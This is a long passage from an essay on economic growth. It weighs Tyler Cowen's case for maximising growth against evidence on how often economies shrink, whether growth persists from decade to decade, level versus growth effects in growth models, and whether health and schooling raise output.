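The second part is always negative. The table gives both, in percentage points a year of output per person. (Some rows are out by a hundredth because of rounding.)

| Countries and period | Long-run growth | From growing years | From shrinking years |
|---|---|---|---|
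| Poorest countries, 1950–2011 | 0.85 | 2.48 | −1.63 |
| Richest countries, 1950–2011 | 2.83 | 3.19 | −0.37 |
| 18 Western countries, 1820–1870 | 1.40 | 2.47 | −1.08 |
| The same 18 countries, 1950–2008 | 2.55 | 2.72 | −0.16 |

In years of growth, the poorest countries grew slightly faster than the richest. But they shrank in 37 per cent of years, compared with 16 per cent for the richest, and by more when they did. By this reckoning, shrinking explains 64 per cent of the gap in growth between the two groups, and 79 per cent of the improvement in growth in 18 Western countries since the early nineteenth century.

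Older records show the same pattern. Before the nineteenth century, Italy and Spain had many booms, but reversals cancelled them out, and neither country had a lasting upward trend in output per person. Italians, for example, became richer after the Black Death but lost the gains once the population began to recover. Britain and the Netherlands kept their gains. Between 1348 and 1870, Italy had more spells of three or more years of growth than either of them, but it also had more spells of shrinking. In China, the Yangzi Delta's economy alternated between growing and shrinking until it reached a new low, according to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025).

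Even the Industrial Revolution fits the pattern. Between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, Britain's average growth in good years slowed from 2.85 to 2.47 per cent, but its average fall in bad years eased from 2.78 to 1.98 per cent, so long-run growth rose.

Broadberry and Wallis consider several explanations for why economies shrink less than they used to. One is that farming is vulnerable to failed harvests, so an economy with less of it should be steadier. But they calculate that this would have made only a modest difference in Britain. If farming had still been as large a share of the economy in 1800–1870 as it was in 1381, growth would have been 1.74 per cent a year instead of 2.07. They also find little support for explanations based on population changes or government attempts to smooth out recessions. The explanation they favour is the development of institutions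 that keep politics stable.

Broadberry and Wallis also reject faster technological progress as the explanation. Faster progress, they argue, should have raised growth in good years as well as softening the bad ones, yet growth in good years slowed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the swings in output could have become smaller as progress sped up. Suppose yearly growth follows a bell curve whose average rises from 1.4 to 2.55 per cent, while its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the years differ, falls from 4 points to 2.2. The contribution of growing years to average growth then goes from 2.4 to 2.7 points, and that of shrinking years from −1.0 to −0.1. Those are almost exactly the changes that Broadberry and Wallis found in the 18 Western countries. Better technology could therefore explain much of the improvement, with greater stability hiding its effect on the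 good years.

Output per person in rich countries has seldom fallen since 1950. This is encouraging for Cowen, but the pattern is discouragingly recent. In the four European countries with the longest records, output per person fell in about half of all years before the nineteenth century.

### Fast growth rarely continues

A country that keeps its gains may still fail to keep growing quickly. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Cowen's ally Lant Pritchett and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36 between countries' growth in one decade and the next since 1950. This means that growth in one decade explains between 6 and 13 per cent of the differences in countries' growth in the next. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the correlation was roughly zero.

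A country that grew four percentage points faster than average in one decade will probably grow only about one point faster in the next. Forecasters have often ignored this. In his 1961 textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the United States by the 1980s, and until the end of that decade many people expected Japan to keep growing faster than everyone else.

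When a country's growth rate falls back to the average, the country keeps its past gains in output. Suppose it grows by 6 per cent a year for a decade and then drops to the world average of 2 per cent. At the end of the decade it is 47 per cent richer than if it had grown at 2 per cent throughout, and that lead then stays at 47 per cent rather than continuing to grow.

Countries also tend not to recover the output they lose in a bad decade. Pritchett and Summers found that from 1980 to 2011 slow growth was even less persistent than fast growth. The coefficient linking past growth to future growth was 0.07 for countries below the average and 0.44 for those above it. After a terrible decade, a country typically returns to about average growth, which is not fast enough to make up the lost output. This fits with what Cerra and Saxena found about crises.

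Pritchett and Summers conclude that a country's climate, culture and institutions probably affect how rich it becomes more than how fast it keeps growing. These features change slowly, so if they determined growth rates, growth rates should persist, but they don't. This complicates Cowen's main advice for helping the distant future, which is to invest in good institutions. It suggests that good institutions bring a large gain once, and that a country has to improve them again to get another.

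He can reply that Pritchett and Summers compare countries with one another, and that a poor country copying the technology of rich ones will grow more slowly as it catches up. Their figures cannot show whether the richest countries, which have to invent new technology, could all grow faster together.

### Level effects and growth effects in theory

The richest countries have grown at remarkably steady rates. Pritchett and Summers show this with a forecast that uses only Denmark's output per person before the First World War and its growth rate at the time, 1.9 per cent a year. Extrapolating for 94 years gives an output per person of $23,212 in 2010, in 1990 dollars, which is little more than 1 per cent below the true figure of $23,513. They warn that the forecast worked because Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate. Even so, Denmark stayed on roughly the same path through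 two world wars, the arrival of universal schooling and a vast expansion of science.

Robert Solow's model of 1956 offers one explanation. Output depends on labour, capital and technology. A country that saves more builds more machines, but each extra machine adds less than the one before, while every machine wears out and needs replacing. Eventually all the extra saving goes on replacements. From then on output per worker follows the path

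y = A × (s / (n + g + d))^(a / (1 − a))

where A is technology, s is the share of income saved, n is population growth, g is the growth of technology, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and a is capital's share of income. Suppose a is one third and a country raises its saving rate from 20 to 25 per cent. Output per worker ends up 12 per cent higher. With typical values for the other quantities, half of that gain arrives within about 13 years. Growth is faster during those years, then returns to g. More saving has a level effect, and only faster technological progress can have a permanent growth effect.

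Solow took technological progress as given. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which researchers produce it, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the rate of progress. Strange Loop Canon refers to this kind of growth when it argues that tax changes will do little for long-run growth unless they lead to more ideas.

Charles Jones, an economist then at Stanford, pointed out in 1995 that this doesn't match experience. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, and growth had not sped up. His alternative, known as the semi-endogenous model, can be written in simplified form as

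new technology per year = θ × R × A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, θ is a constant, and φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. In Romer's model φ is 1. Jones argued that it must be less than 1, which means that a constant number of researchers cannot keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. In the long run technology grows at n / (1 − φ), where n is now the growth rate of the number of researchers.

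If φ is −1, discoveries get harder as technology advances, and technology grows by 2 per cent a year when the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent. A government that doubles the number of researchers once, and then lets it grow as before, eventually has technology 41 per cent better than it would have been, but technology still grows by 2 per cent a year. So even research, the most promising candidate for a growth effect, has only a level effect in this model, unless the number of researchers keeps growing faster than before.

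The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, and Cowen expects the world's population to level off and then decline a little. If the number of researchers levelled off too, and φ were −1, technology would keep improving, but the gains would not compound, because each doubling would take four times as long as the last. The outlook is better if research effort can keep growing in some other way, or if something besides invention compounds, as skills do in a model by Robert Lucas.

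If growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent for ten years and then falls back, output ends up about 10 per cent higher than it would have been, and stays 10 per cent higher (1.03 divided by 1.02, raised to the power 10). If growth instead stays at 3 per cent for a century, output ends up about 2.65 times as high as it would have been. On the theories of Solow and Jones, most successful reforms resemble the ten-year case.

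Cowen could accept this and recommend a fresh reform every decade, since ten such bursts in a row would also multiply output by 2.65. But the reforms would have to keep coming, each as effective as the last. A lasting 10 per cent gain in output is still worth having, but so is any other lasting improvement, such as permanently less corrupt courts. Output was supposed to be special because its gains compound, but a level effect only grows in step with the rest of the economy.

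### Cowen's worst fear

Cowen writes that if progress reverts to the mean, recommending growth is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In the interview with Wiblin, he called this pessimism the main rival to his own view, noted that many ancient Greeks believed something like it, and said he couldn't refute it. He argued instead that if the chance that history goes into reverse is, say, 37 per cent and the chance of progress is 63 per cent, progress still dominates the calculation, because much more is at stake if it happens. He added that pessimism may be partly self-fulfilling, which is a reason to act hopefully but not evidence that the hope is justified.

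For most of recorded history, people would have had good reason to fear that gains in output would not last. In Italy, the booms of the four centuries before 1700 produced no lasting gain. The fear fits the modern record much less well. The economies of the 18 Western countries have shrunk in only about one year in eight since 1950, and when a country's growth rate reverts to the mean, it returns to about 2 per cent rather than zero.

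A slow reversion, however, would be much harder to notice than a collapse. If gains in output faded by 1 per cent a year, two thirds of a gain would be left after forty years, and the usual tests could hardly distinguish it from a permanent one. Rudebusch thought such cases unimportant because macroeconomists are seldom interested in anything more than ten years away. But Cowen is interested in centuries, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent of the gain would remain. Fading at that rate would shrink distant benefits about as much as a 1 per cent discount rate, which Cowen rejects on moral grounds. Two centuries of modern growth are too short a record to rule out such slow fading.

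## How could health, education and productivity compound together?

Healthy children learn more, educated workers produce more, and richer countries can afford better clinics and schools. If these links are strong enough, gains in health and education build on themselves, which is Cowen's reason for singling out output. Someone who wants to help distant generations would then have no obvious reason to aim at output alone and expect health and education to follow.

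In development economics, Bloom, Khoury and colleagues make the fullest recent case for the links in *Spurring Economic Growth through Human Development* (2021). They describe how higher incomes let families and governments spend more on health and education, and how better health and education then raise growth. They were advising poor countries and didn't discuss Cowen's principle, and they recommend clinics and schools as a way to raise GDP. But if they are right about how growth works, output is only one part of a loop, and it may not be the cheapest part to invest in.

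### From health to schooling to output, and back

Sick children miss school and learn less when they are there. Sick adults lose working days and get less done when they do work. Longer lives also make it more worthwhile to prepare for the future. Suppose a year of school costs a teenager a year's wages and raises later earnings by 8 per cent. That year of school takes twelve and a half years of work to pay for itself, so it is a bad investment for someone who expects to work for only ten. People who expect to live into old age also have more reason to save, and their savings pay for machines and buildings.

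Bloom and colleagues list several ways education then raises output. Educated people produce more, adopt foreign technology more readily, are more likely to start successful firms, and make their colleagues more productive. Some become researchers, and technological progress depends on researchers in both Romer's and Jones's models. Education also improves the next generation's health, since parents who can read and understand medical advice are better able to keep their children alive and well.

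Higher productivity provides the money for health and education. When an hour's work yields more, families can buy better food and manage without their children's wages, and governments collect more tax at the same rates. Governments may not spend that extra revenue on clinics and schools, so this link can be weak even in a fast-growing country.

Some investments belong to several parts of the loop. In a shorter article with the same title, Bloom and colleagues report that electricity is associated with faster growth when it is combined with schooling. They suggest that lit classrooms allow longer hours of study and help schools keep their teachers. Economists normally count a power line as physical capital, but some of its benefit comes through what children learn.

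The links can also drag a country down. Bloom and colleagues explain how with a version of Solow's model:

capital next year = s × F(A, K, H) + (1 − d) × K

K is physical capital (such as factories and roads), H is human capital, and F is the output a country gets from them with technology A. As before, s is the share of income saved and d is the rate at which capital wears out. In a poverty trap, people in a country with less than a threshold level of capital save too little to replace what wears out, so capital shrinks and the country gets poorer.

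One way out is a "big push", in which a government or foreign donors build enough factories and roads to carry the country over the threshold at once. The other is to raise H. People then produce and save more with the capital they have, which lowers the threshold.

High birth rates can keep a country in the trap, because parents with many children have less to spend on each child's schooling, and children with little schooling tend to have large families themselves. Disease can do the same when it makes lives so short that families see little point in education. Building schools doesn't help much in that case, because few people want to use them.

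Human capital can also be lost quickly. In sub-Saharan Africa, life expectancy rose from 40 years in 1960 to 50 in 1990, then fell to 46 by 2001, largely because of AIDS (Bloom, Canning and Jamison, 2004). Health needs upkeep, and a skill is lost when the person who has it dies, unless someone else has learned it. Knight thought that knowledge, by contrast, needs no upkeep once people have it.

### Skills that grow in proportion to themselves

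Human capital and output can reinforce each other without compounding. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in output raises human capital by half a per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in human capital raises output by half a per cent. An initial 1 per cent gain in output then adds a further quarter of a per cent through human capital, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of about 1.33 per cent. The feedback makes the one-off gain in output a third larger but doesn't change the growth rate.

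The best-known account of how human capital could keep growing dates from 1988. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, assumed that people divide their working time between producing and learning, and that

new skill per year = B × (1 − u) × h

Here h is a worker's present level of skill, u is the share of time spent on production, and B is the rate at which skill would grow if people did nothing but learn. Because h is on the right-hand side, a society with twice as much skill gains twice as much skill from the same hours of study. Skill therefore grows at a constant percentage rate as long as people keep studying.

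Lucas fitted the model to American data and put B at 5 per cent a year and the share of time spent learning at 18 per cent. Multiplying the two gives skill growth of 0.9 per cent a year. Output per person grows faster, at 1.4 per cent a year, because in this version of the model skilled people also make everyone around them more productive.

In Lucas's model, output depends on skill, but skill depends only on time spent learning. A gift of machines would therefore make a country richer but would not raise its long-run growth rate. This is closer to Knight's view, in which knowledge compounds and raises output, than to a loop in which knowledge and output raise each other.

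The model also bears on Kim's question about community colleges. Workers are not paid for the benefits their skills bring to other people, so they learn less than would be best for everyone. Under one common assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, Lucas calculated that Americans should put nearly three times as much effort into learning, and that consumption per person would then grow about two percentage points faster. Under two other assumptions, the gain is about one percentage point. However, he drew almost no policy conclusions, because Solow's model, which has no such gain, fits the American data equally well.

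The argument assumes that an hour of study adds to a society's skill in proportion to the skill it already has. If doubling that skill less than doubled the gain from an hour of study, the growth rate of skill would eventually fall towards zero, however hard people studied. Jones made a similar objection to Romer about discoveries. Experience seems to suggest diminishing returns to study, since people learn quickly when they are young, then more slowly, then hardly at all. Lucas replied that older people may study less simply because they have fewer years left to benefit from it.

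That may explain what happens within a lifetime, but compounding over centuries also requires skill to pass from one generation to the next. Lucas acknowledged that each generation must start from a level proportional to what its elders had reached. A mathematician's baby can't do calculus, but will grow up in a home, a school and a society where it is easier to learn than it was for Newton's contemporaries. Lucas concluded that accumulating human capital is a social activity in a way that accumulating machines is not. He is surely right, but it doesn't follow that each generation's head start will be proportionately as large as the last.

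### Why early learning makes later learning easier

Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, looked at how skills build on one another within a single childhood. They divided childhood into stages, with

skills at the next stage = f(parents' characteristics, skills now, investment now)

where investment includes anything adults do to help a child develop. They gave this formula two important properties. The first, self-productivity, means that more skill now leads to more skill later, sometimes of another kind. A child who feels secure explores more, for example, and so learns more. The second, dynamic complementarity, means that skill acquired now makes later investment more effective. A child who can already read gets more out of a history lesson. Together, in their phrase, "skills beget skills".

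This would explain why helping disadvantaged children early seems to work much better than helping them late. Cunha and Heckman report high returns to good preschool programmes but low returns to job training and adult literacy programmes for people who were neglected as children. A government that funds the early programmes can therefore reduce inequality and raise output at the same time, whereas with the later ones it often has to choose between those goals. By this reasoning, some of the money Kim wants for community colleges might do more good in nurseries.

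Complementarity also means that early investment loses much of its value if nobody follows it up. Cunha and Heckman cite a study of minority children in Head Start, an American preschool programme, whose performance declined after they left it and returned to disadvantaged surroundings. A society therefore can't pay for preschool once and expect the gains to grow by themselves, as a Crusonia plant would.

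*Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory fairly directly, using data from a randomised trial in rural China. Trained visitors spent an hour a week showing parents and grandparents how to teach small children. Children of the same age got the same lesson, but some had joined at 10 months old and others as late as 25 months, so the late starters had missed earlier lessons. Late starters passed the first task at each new level of difficulty less often, and the difference was largest among children who had begun with low ability. Earlier lessons apparently made later ones easier to learn from, although children who had been in the programme longer may also have been more used to the visitors and their tasks.

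But Agostinelli and Wiswall estimated in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation* that, among American children aged 5 and 6, extra investment by parents does more for those with fewer skills. If skill always made investment more productive, the opposite would be true. Heckman and colleagues themselves say that complementarity varies with age and ability. Both studies support helping disadvantaged children early, but not the rule that learning always speeds up as skill accumulates.

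Cunha and Heckman explain why money spent on a child at age three may be worth more than money spent at eighteen. This effect ends with childhood, and it could occur in a society whose average skill never rose. Their formula does include the parents' characteristics, so a well-taught generation should be better at teaching the next. Human capital could compound across generations this way, but they don't claim that the gain is proportional, as Lucas's model requires.

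### Which should come first?

In *Economic Growth and Human Development* (2000), the economists Gustav Ranis, Frances Stewart and Alejandro Ramirez looked for these loops by comparing several dozen developing countries between 1960 and 1992. They used "human development" to mean mainly better health and education, and found significant links between it and economic growth in both directions. Growth did more for human development where governments spent more on social services and where more girls went to school. Human development did more for growth in countries that invested more and spread income more equally.

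They then sorted countries into four groups by whether they did better or worse than the average developing country on growth and on human development. Countries above average on both were in a virtuous cycle, and those below average on both were in a vicious one. The rest were lopsided, above average on only one.

Countries that were ahead on only human development or only growth matter most to the argument with Cowen. Some that were ahead on human development later moved into a virtuous cycle, while those ahead on growth did not and tended to fall into a vicious cycle. Ranis, Stewart and Ramirez concluded that a government that has to choose should put human development first.

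This is less convincing than it sounds. Few countries changed groups, and those that did differed in many other ways, including their politics and export prices. There is also a statistical problem, because Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Its record on health and schooling is probably much steadier.

Suppose each country's growth is above or below average at random in each period, while its record on human development never changes. About half the countries that were ahead only on human development will then move into a virtuous cycle by luck. About half of those that were ahead only on growth will fall into a vicious cycle, and none will reach a virtuous one. This closely resembles the pattern in the study, even though human development has no effect on growth in this example. So although the study's finding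 is good evidence that fast growth alone doesn't guarantee a virtuous cycle, it is weak evidence that human development causes one.

### An illustration with two quantities

A small model with invented numbers shows what mutual reinforcement would mean for someone who wants to maximise output. Let Y be output and H be human capital, and suppose that

Y next year = 1.01Y + 0.02H

H next year = 0.03Y + 1.00H

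Without the links between output and human capital, output would grow by 1 per cent a year and human capital wouldn't grow at all. With the links, both grow by 3 per cent a year if they start at 100, reaching 103 after the first year. Two thirds of the growth in output comes from human capital, and all the growth in human capital comes from output.

Now suppose a donor offers the country either one extra unit of output (Y) or one extra unit of human capital (H). The extra unit of Y eventually adds 0.6 × 1.03^t to both quantities, where t is the number of years since the gift, and the extra unit of H eventually adds 0.4 × 1.03^t to both. The table shows how the effects approach these amounts over time.

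| Years later | Output added by one unit of Y | Output added by one unit of H | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 20 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 34% |
| 50 | 2.78 | 1.61 | 58% |
| 100 | 11.58 | 7.63 | 66% |

In the long run, a unit of human capital is worth two thirds as much as a unit of output, even to someone who cares only about output. An output maximiser should therefore invest in human capital whenever it costs less than that. A government that looks only ten years ahead would value it less than a fifth as much and would usually decide against investing. So the more weight people give to the distant future, as Cowen says they should, the stronger the case for investing in health and education.

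Likewise, someone who cares only about human capital should, in the long run, prefer an extra unit of output to an equally priced unit of human capital, because the output eventually adds more human capital. In this model, both kinds of maximiser therefore want the same purchases if they look far enough ahead, though they may disagree about prices and the strength of the links between output and human capital.

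The answer of two thirds depends on the numbers. If the 0.02 were zero, human capital would never add anything to output, and an output maximiser should pay nothing for it. That is a real possibility, since Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) found that growth in human capital did not help to explain growth in income per person. Human capital also has no natural unit, so there is no unit price to look up. A government would have to compare actual programmes, such as a vaccination campaign and a tax cut of the same cost.

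### Can health and schooling keep rising?

One objection is that lifespans and years of schooling can't keep rising forever, while output has no obvious limit. Human capital might therefore add to a country's growth for a while and then stop doing so.

In the two-quantity model, suppose human capital stops rising at 100 when output is also 100. Output still grows by 3 per cent in the first year. But the same amount of human capital has to support a growing economy, so growth slows to 1.7 per cent after fifty years and 1.3 per cent after a hundred, and keeps falling towards 1 per cent. After a century output is 6 times its original level, instead of 19 times.

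Bloom and colleagues' figures show signs of such a slowdown. Life expectancy in high-income countries rose by 2.3 years per decade from 1960 to 1990, but by 1.8 years per decade from 1990 to 2001. Even the faster rise, from 69 years to 76, was only about 0.3 per cent a year. Life expectancy kept rising by about two years each decade, but it wasn't compounding.

A quantity that rises by a fixed amount each decade can make another quantity compound. Suppose each extra year of school makes people 10 per cent more productive. If average schooling rises by one year per decade, productivity compounds at about 1 per cent a year. But after three centuries people would spend thirty more years at school than they do now, which would leave them little time to work.

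Schools could instead teach more in the same number of years. A medical student today learns far more useful things than one in 1900 did, without needing to study for many times as long. This is a good answer to the objection, but it means that the compounding comes from the ideas schools pass on rather than from years of schooling. Health may be similar, since longer and fitter lives depend partly on new medicines. If so, human capital can keep growing only as long as people keep discovering things.

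In Jones's model, output growth also fades if the number of researchers levels off, and a country needs healthy, educated people to become researchers. A limit on human capital would therefore make Cowen's promised tripling of income harder to achieve, as it does in the two-quantity model. Such a limit is no reason to think that output could keep compounding at the old rate without health and education.

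### Does Cowen's principle already include them?

Cowen can accept nearly all of this, since he answered Kim that wise spending on education raises growth anyway. In his Cato Unbound essay, he grants that health matters "above and beyond wealth", but adds that healthier people are likely to produce more. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he said he expected cleaner air in Beijing to make people healthier, the city easier to live in, and Chinese society more productive.

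Reviewers of Cowen's book also read him this way. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the example of spending on a poor child's health and education, which brings far more growth in the long run than it costs. Comment's reviewer, who criticises the book elsewhere, thinks Cowen argues well that taxes can raise growth when they pay for wider access to education.

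If schools and clinics cause growth, a society can't maximise growth by letting the economy expand first and paying for them afterwards. It also can't assume that a dollar does the most for the future when the government leaves it with private investors. Cowen's principle still stands, but it can't be used to favour markets over public spending without first working out what each would do for growth.

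Cowen's reply also leaves out the value of health beyond its effect on output. *The Health and Poverty of Nations* (Bloom and Canning, 2003) describes health as both a part of well-being and a form of human capital, and argues that each is a reason to invest in it. A new hip lets an 85-year-old walk to the shops without pain, but she is unlikely to go back to work. If the target is GDP per person, keeping her alive slightly lowers it, because GDP is divided by one more person. Similarly, a girl who learns to read in a country that bars women from most jobs has gained something important, even if she never earns more.

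This omission makes no difference in the two-quantity model. Suppose a society values human capital for its own sake as much as it values output. An extra unit of Y eventually adds 0.6 × 1.03^t to each quantity, or 1.2 × 1.03^t in total, and an extra unit of H adds 0.8 × 1.03^t in total. A unit of H is still worth two thirds as much as a unit of Y. This ratio is the same whatever weights the society chooses, because each investment eventually raises both quantities in the same proportions. So Cowen's reply works well for a vaccination campaign or a primary school, where the benefits to the people they serve also feed back into later growth.

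The argument works badly where the benefits don't feed back into output, as with the new hip. Cowen could say that such benefits count towards Wealth Plus, but then, as with Kerala, he is no longer arguing for output in the ordinary sense. Or he could say that benefits which compound matter more than those which don't, which is consistent with his wish to move spending from the old to the young. That is a moral judgement about whose claims come first, and it needs a better defence than that healthy people work harder. The question will come up more often as countries get richer, because much of the life expectancy that rich countries are now gaining comes after retirement.

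## Do better health and schooling raise output?

It is hard to measure how much health and schooling add to output, because growth also pays for both, and well-governed countries tend to have high incomes, good health and good schools. Economists have therefore looked for cases where health or schooling improved for an unrelated reason. Studies of individuals often find substantial gains in earnings, but estimates from comparisons of countries range from a doubling of output to a steep fall.

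### Life expectancy and national output

Bloom, Canning and Sevilla give one of the most optimistic estimates in *The Effect of Health on Economic Growth* (2001; journal version 2004). They used figures for many countries at ten-year intervals from 1960 to 1990 to work out how much capital, labour, schooling, work experience and health each contributed to growth in output, with life expectancy as the measure of health. They estimated that each extra year of life expectancy raised output by 4 per cent. At that rate, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 would more than double output, even with the same number of workers and machines.

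Growth also improves health, so they used only the part of each decade's gain in life expectancy that they could predict from the decade before. An unexpected boom in the 1980s can't have made people healthier in the 1970s. But this method doesn't rule out the effect of lasting advantages. A country with an honest civil service, for example, might have better health in one decade and faster growth in the next, without one causing the other.

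In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) studied an improvement in health that had little to do with how well each country was run. It came in the 1940s and 1950s, when penicillin, streptomycin and the insecticide DDT spread around the world. In some poor countries life expectancy soon rose from around 40 to over 60. The new remedies helped most in countries where the diseases they worked against had killed the most people. Acemoglu and Johnson used each country's death rates from 15 diseases in about 1940, and the date when a remedy for each disease appeared, to predict how far its mortality would fall. They then compared 47 countries to see whether those with the largest predicted falls went on to grow faster.

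Output per person grew more slowly in countries where life expectancy rose more. A 1 per cent rise in life expectancy increased the population by 1.7 to 2 per cent over the next 40 to 60 years. It increased total GDP by only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and reduced GDP per person by 1.3 to 1.5 per cent. For a country where life expectancy rose from 40 to 60, the 40-year estimates imply that the population nearly doubled, total output rose by 14 per cent, and output per person ended up 41 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

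Acemoglu and Johnson checked whether countries with a lot of malaria and tuberculosis were already following different trends. They found that their predictions had no relation to changes in life expectancy, population or output from 1900 to 1940.

They explain the result with Solow's model. When fewer people die young, more people have to share the same land and machines, at least until savings pay for more machines. While land and capital are fixed,

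effect on output per person = L × productivity gain − (1 − L) × population gain

where L is labour's share of income, and each term is the percentage change that follows a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy. Acemoglu and Johnson set L at one third, because land matters so much in farming countries. A population gain of 1.7 per cent then lowers output per person by 1.1 per cent, so an overall fall of 1.3 per cent leaves no room for any gain in productivity.

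One third is an unusually low value for L. If L is 0.6, population growth lowers output per person by only 0.7 per cent, and a fall of 1.3 per cent would mean that better health made workers less productive. That is hard to believe, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the weak response of total GDP a potential puzzle. But their estimate has a wide margin of error. A true effect of about −0.2 is just within that margin, and would fit a simpler explanation, that healthier workers produce more but population growth slightly outweighs the gain.

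In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013), Bloom, Canning and Fink objected that the countries with the most disease in 1940 also had the lowest life expectancy. Poor health in 1940 may have caused slow growth later, because a child weakened by malaria in 1940 was a less productive worker in 1965. When they added life expectancy in 1940 to the comparison, they found that growth rose with both initial health and improvements in health.

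Across the 47 countries, life expectancy in 1940 and the later gain have a correlation of −0.97, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Once the equation includes initial life expectancy, predicted mortality barely predicts the actual gain, and the natural experiment of the 1940s can no longer settle whether better health raises output. Bloom, Canning and Fink accept that they haven't shown that better health causes growth. Their figures imply that one more year of life expectancy raises income by 5 to 15 per cent over 60 years, but they suspect that health is partly a proxy for factors such as education.

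Acemoglu and Johnson's (2014) reply, also called *Disease and Development*, used life expectancy in 1900 instead, which is less closely tied to deaths in 1940. For 1940 to 2000, a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy still lowered output per person by 0.9 per cent. For 1940 to 1980, the effect shrank from −1.3 to −0.1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.8. When they subtracted the largest delayed benefit that studies of individuals could justify, the remaining effect was still negative.

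They conclude that there is no evidence of a positive effect, which fairly describes their results, but a range from −0.9 to +0.7 doesn't rule one out. The 60-year estimates are stronger evidence against a positive effect, and the longer period also gives healthier children more time to grow up and start work.

### Why the gains are slow and small

In *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?*, Ashraf, Lester and Weil (2009) built a model economy from other researchers' findings about individuals, rather than comparing countries. They then raised life expectancy in the model from 40 to 60 all at once and tracked the effects.

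Better health eventually makes each worker about 15 per cent more productive. Children also stay at school for four or five months longer. But many of the people who survive are small children, who need food and teaching for years before they start work. For every 100 people of working age, the number of dependants rises from 69 to 79. When the larger generations start work, they have to share the existing machines, and after 30 years each worker has about 10 per cent less capital than before. Parents take 50 years to adjust fully to more of their children surviving. By the time the population stabilises, it is about one and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been, on the same amount of land.

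As a result, output per person stays below its old path for about 30 years and eventually ends up about 15 per cent above it. If parents adjust within 25 years, output per person overtakes its old path after about 20 years and ends up 18 per cent above it. This is one reason Ashraf, Lester and Weil recommend family planning alongside better health care.

Ending a single disease does much less. By their calculations, ending malaria in a typical country in sub-Saharan Africa would eventually raise output per person by about 2 per cent. Other economists had claimed it could add up to 2.6 percentage points a year to the continent's growth. Ending malaria would lower output per person at first, because it mostly saves young children. Ending tuberculosis, which kills more people of working age, would raise it straight away.

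The model assumes that technology grows at a rate that nothing else in the model can change, so better health can raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether better health raises long-run growth. If some of the surviving children became inventors, the true gain would be larger than the model's estimate, though this probably matters little for a poor country that gets most of its technology from abroad.

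Bloom and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared countries between 1980 and 2015 and found that where life expectancy rose by 10 per cent, GDP per person grew faster, by 1 percentage point a year over the next five years and by 0.4 points a year over 35 years. Growing 0.4 points faster for 35 years makes a country nearly 15 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. They call these results associations, because no statistical method can fully separate the effect of health on growth from the effect of growth on health.

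The table applies each estimate to a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 years. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and hold different things constant.

| Estimate | Period | Change in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, Canning and Sevilla | Other inputs held fixed | +119% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 35 years | about +80% |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Long run | +15% |
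| Acemoglu and Johnson, allowing for health in 1900 | 40 years | −4% |
| Acemoglu and Johnson, original estimate | 40 years | −41% |

The most believable figure is 15 per cent, because it rests on effects measured in individuals and includes the costs of a larger population. The figures at both extremes are so large that they probably reflect other differences between healthy and unhealthy countries. A separate calculation in Weil's *Accounting for the Effect of Health on Economic Growth* also points to a modest effect. A country near the top of the world's income distribution produced 20.5 times as much per worker as one near the bottom, and would still have produced 17.9 times as much if all countries had been equally healthy.

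### What happens to individuals

In 1910 John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million to fight hookworm, a gut parasite, across eleven southern American states. The economist Hoyt Bleakley later compared places where many children had worms with places where few did. According to *Deworming and Development*, his results implied that persistent infection in childhood reduced schooling by 2.1 years and adult income by 40 per cent. That would explain 22 per cent of the income gap between the American North and South in 1900.

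David Roodman (2017) re-examined this study for GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was not convinced. The original data were no longer available, so his team rebuilt them from century-old books and reports, and added census samples that made the dataset about 100 times larger. Children in the wormy areas had been catching up at school, but that seems to have begun around 1880, thirty years before the campaign. Adult earnings had also risen steadily for generations, and did not rise faster for the children the campaign should have helped.

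Bleakley's work on malaria has held up better. *Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (Bleakley 2008) studied campaigns in the United States around 1920 and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico around 1955. Relative to people from areas with little malaria, people born in malarial areas after the campaigns earned more as adults than the generation before them. Roodman checked this too, in GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas*, and mostly agreed, finding that incomes rose faster at about the expected time in the three Latin American countries and perhaps in the American South. The gains may be smaller elsewhere. In India, *Early-life malaria exposure and adult outcomes* (2010) found only modest increases in household consumption for men of prime working age.

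The best evidence on deworming comes from an experiment in western Kenya, where a charity began treating children at 75 primary schools in the late 1990s. It phased the schools in over several years, in an order unrelated to how well they were doing, so some children got two or three more years of treatment than others. Joan Hamory, Edward Miguel and colleagues traced the pupils twenty years later and reported in 2021 that those with the extra years of treatment consumed 14 per cent more and earned 13 per cent more per hour. They were also more likely to live in cities and spent more hours working outside farming. The estimates for consumption and earnings both have wide margins of error, and most of the benefit went to men and to people who had been older when the treatment began.

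The next generation may benefit as well. In 2023 Michael Walker and colleagues reported that the children of people who had received the extra treatment were 22 per cent less likely to die before age five. This is one of the few direct signs that health gains can pass from parents to children, which would have to happen for health to compound.

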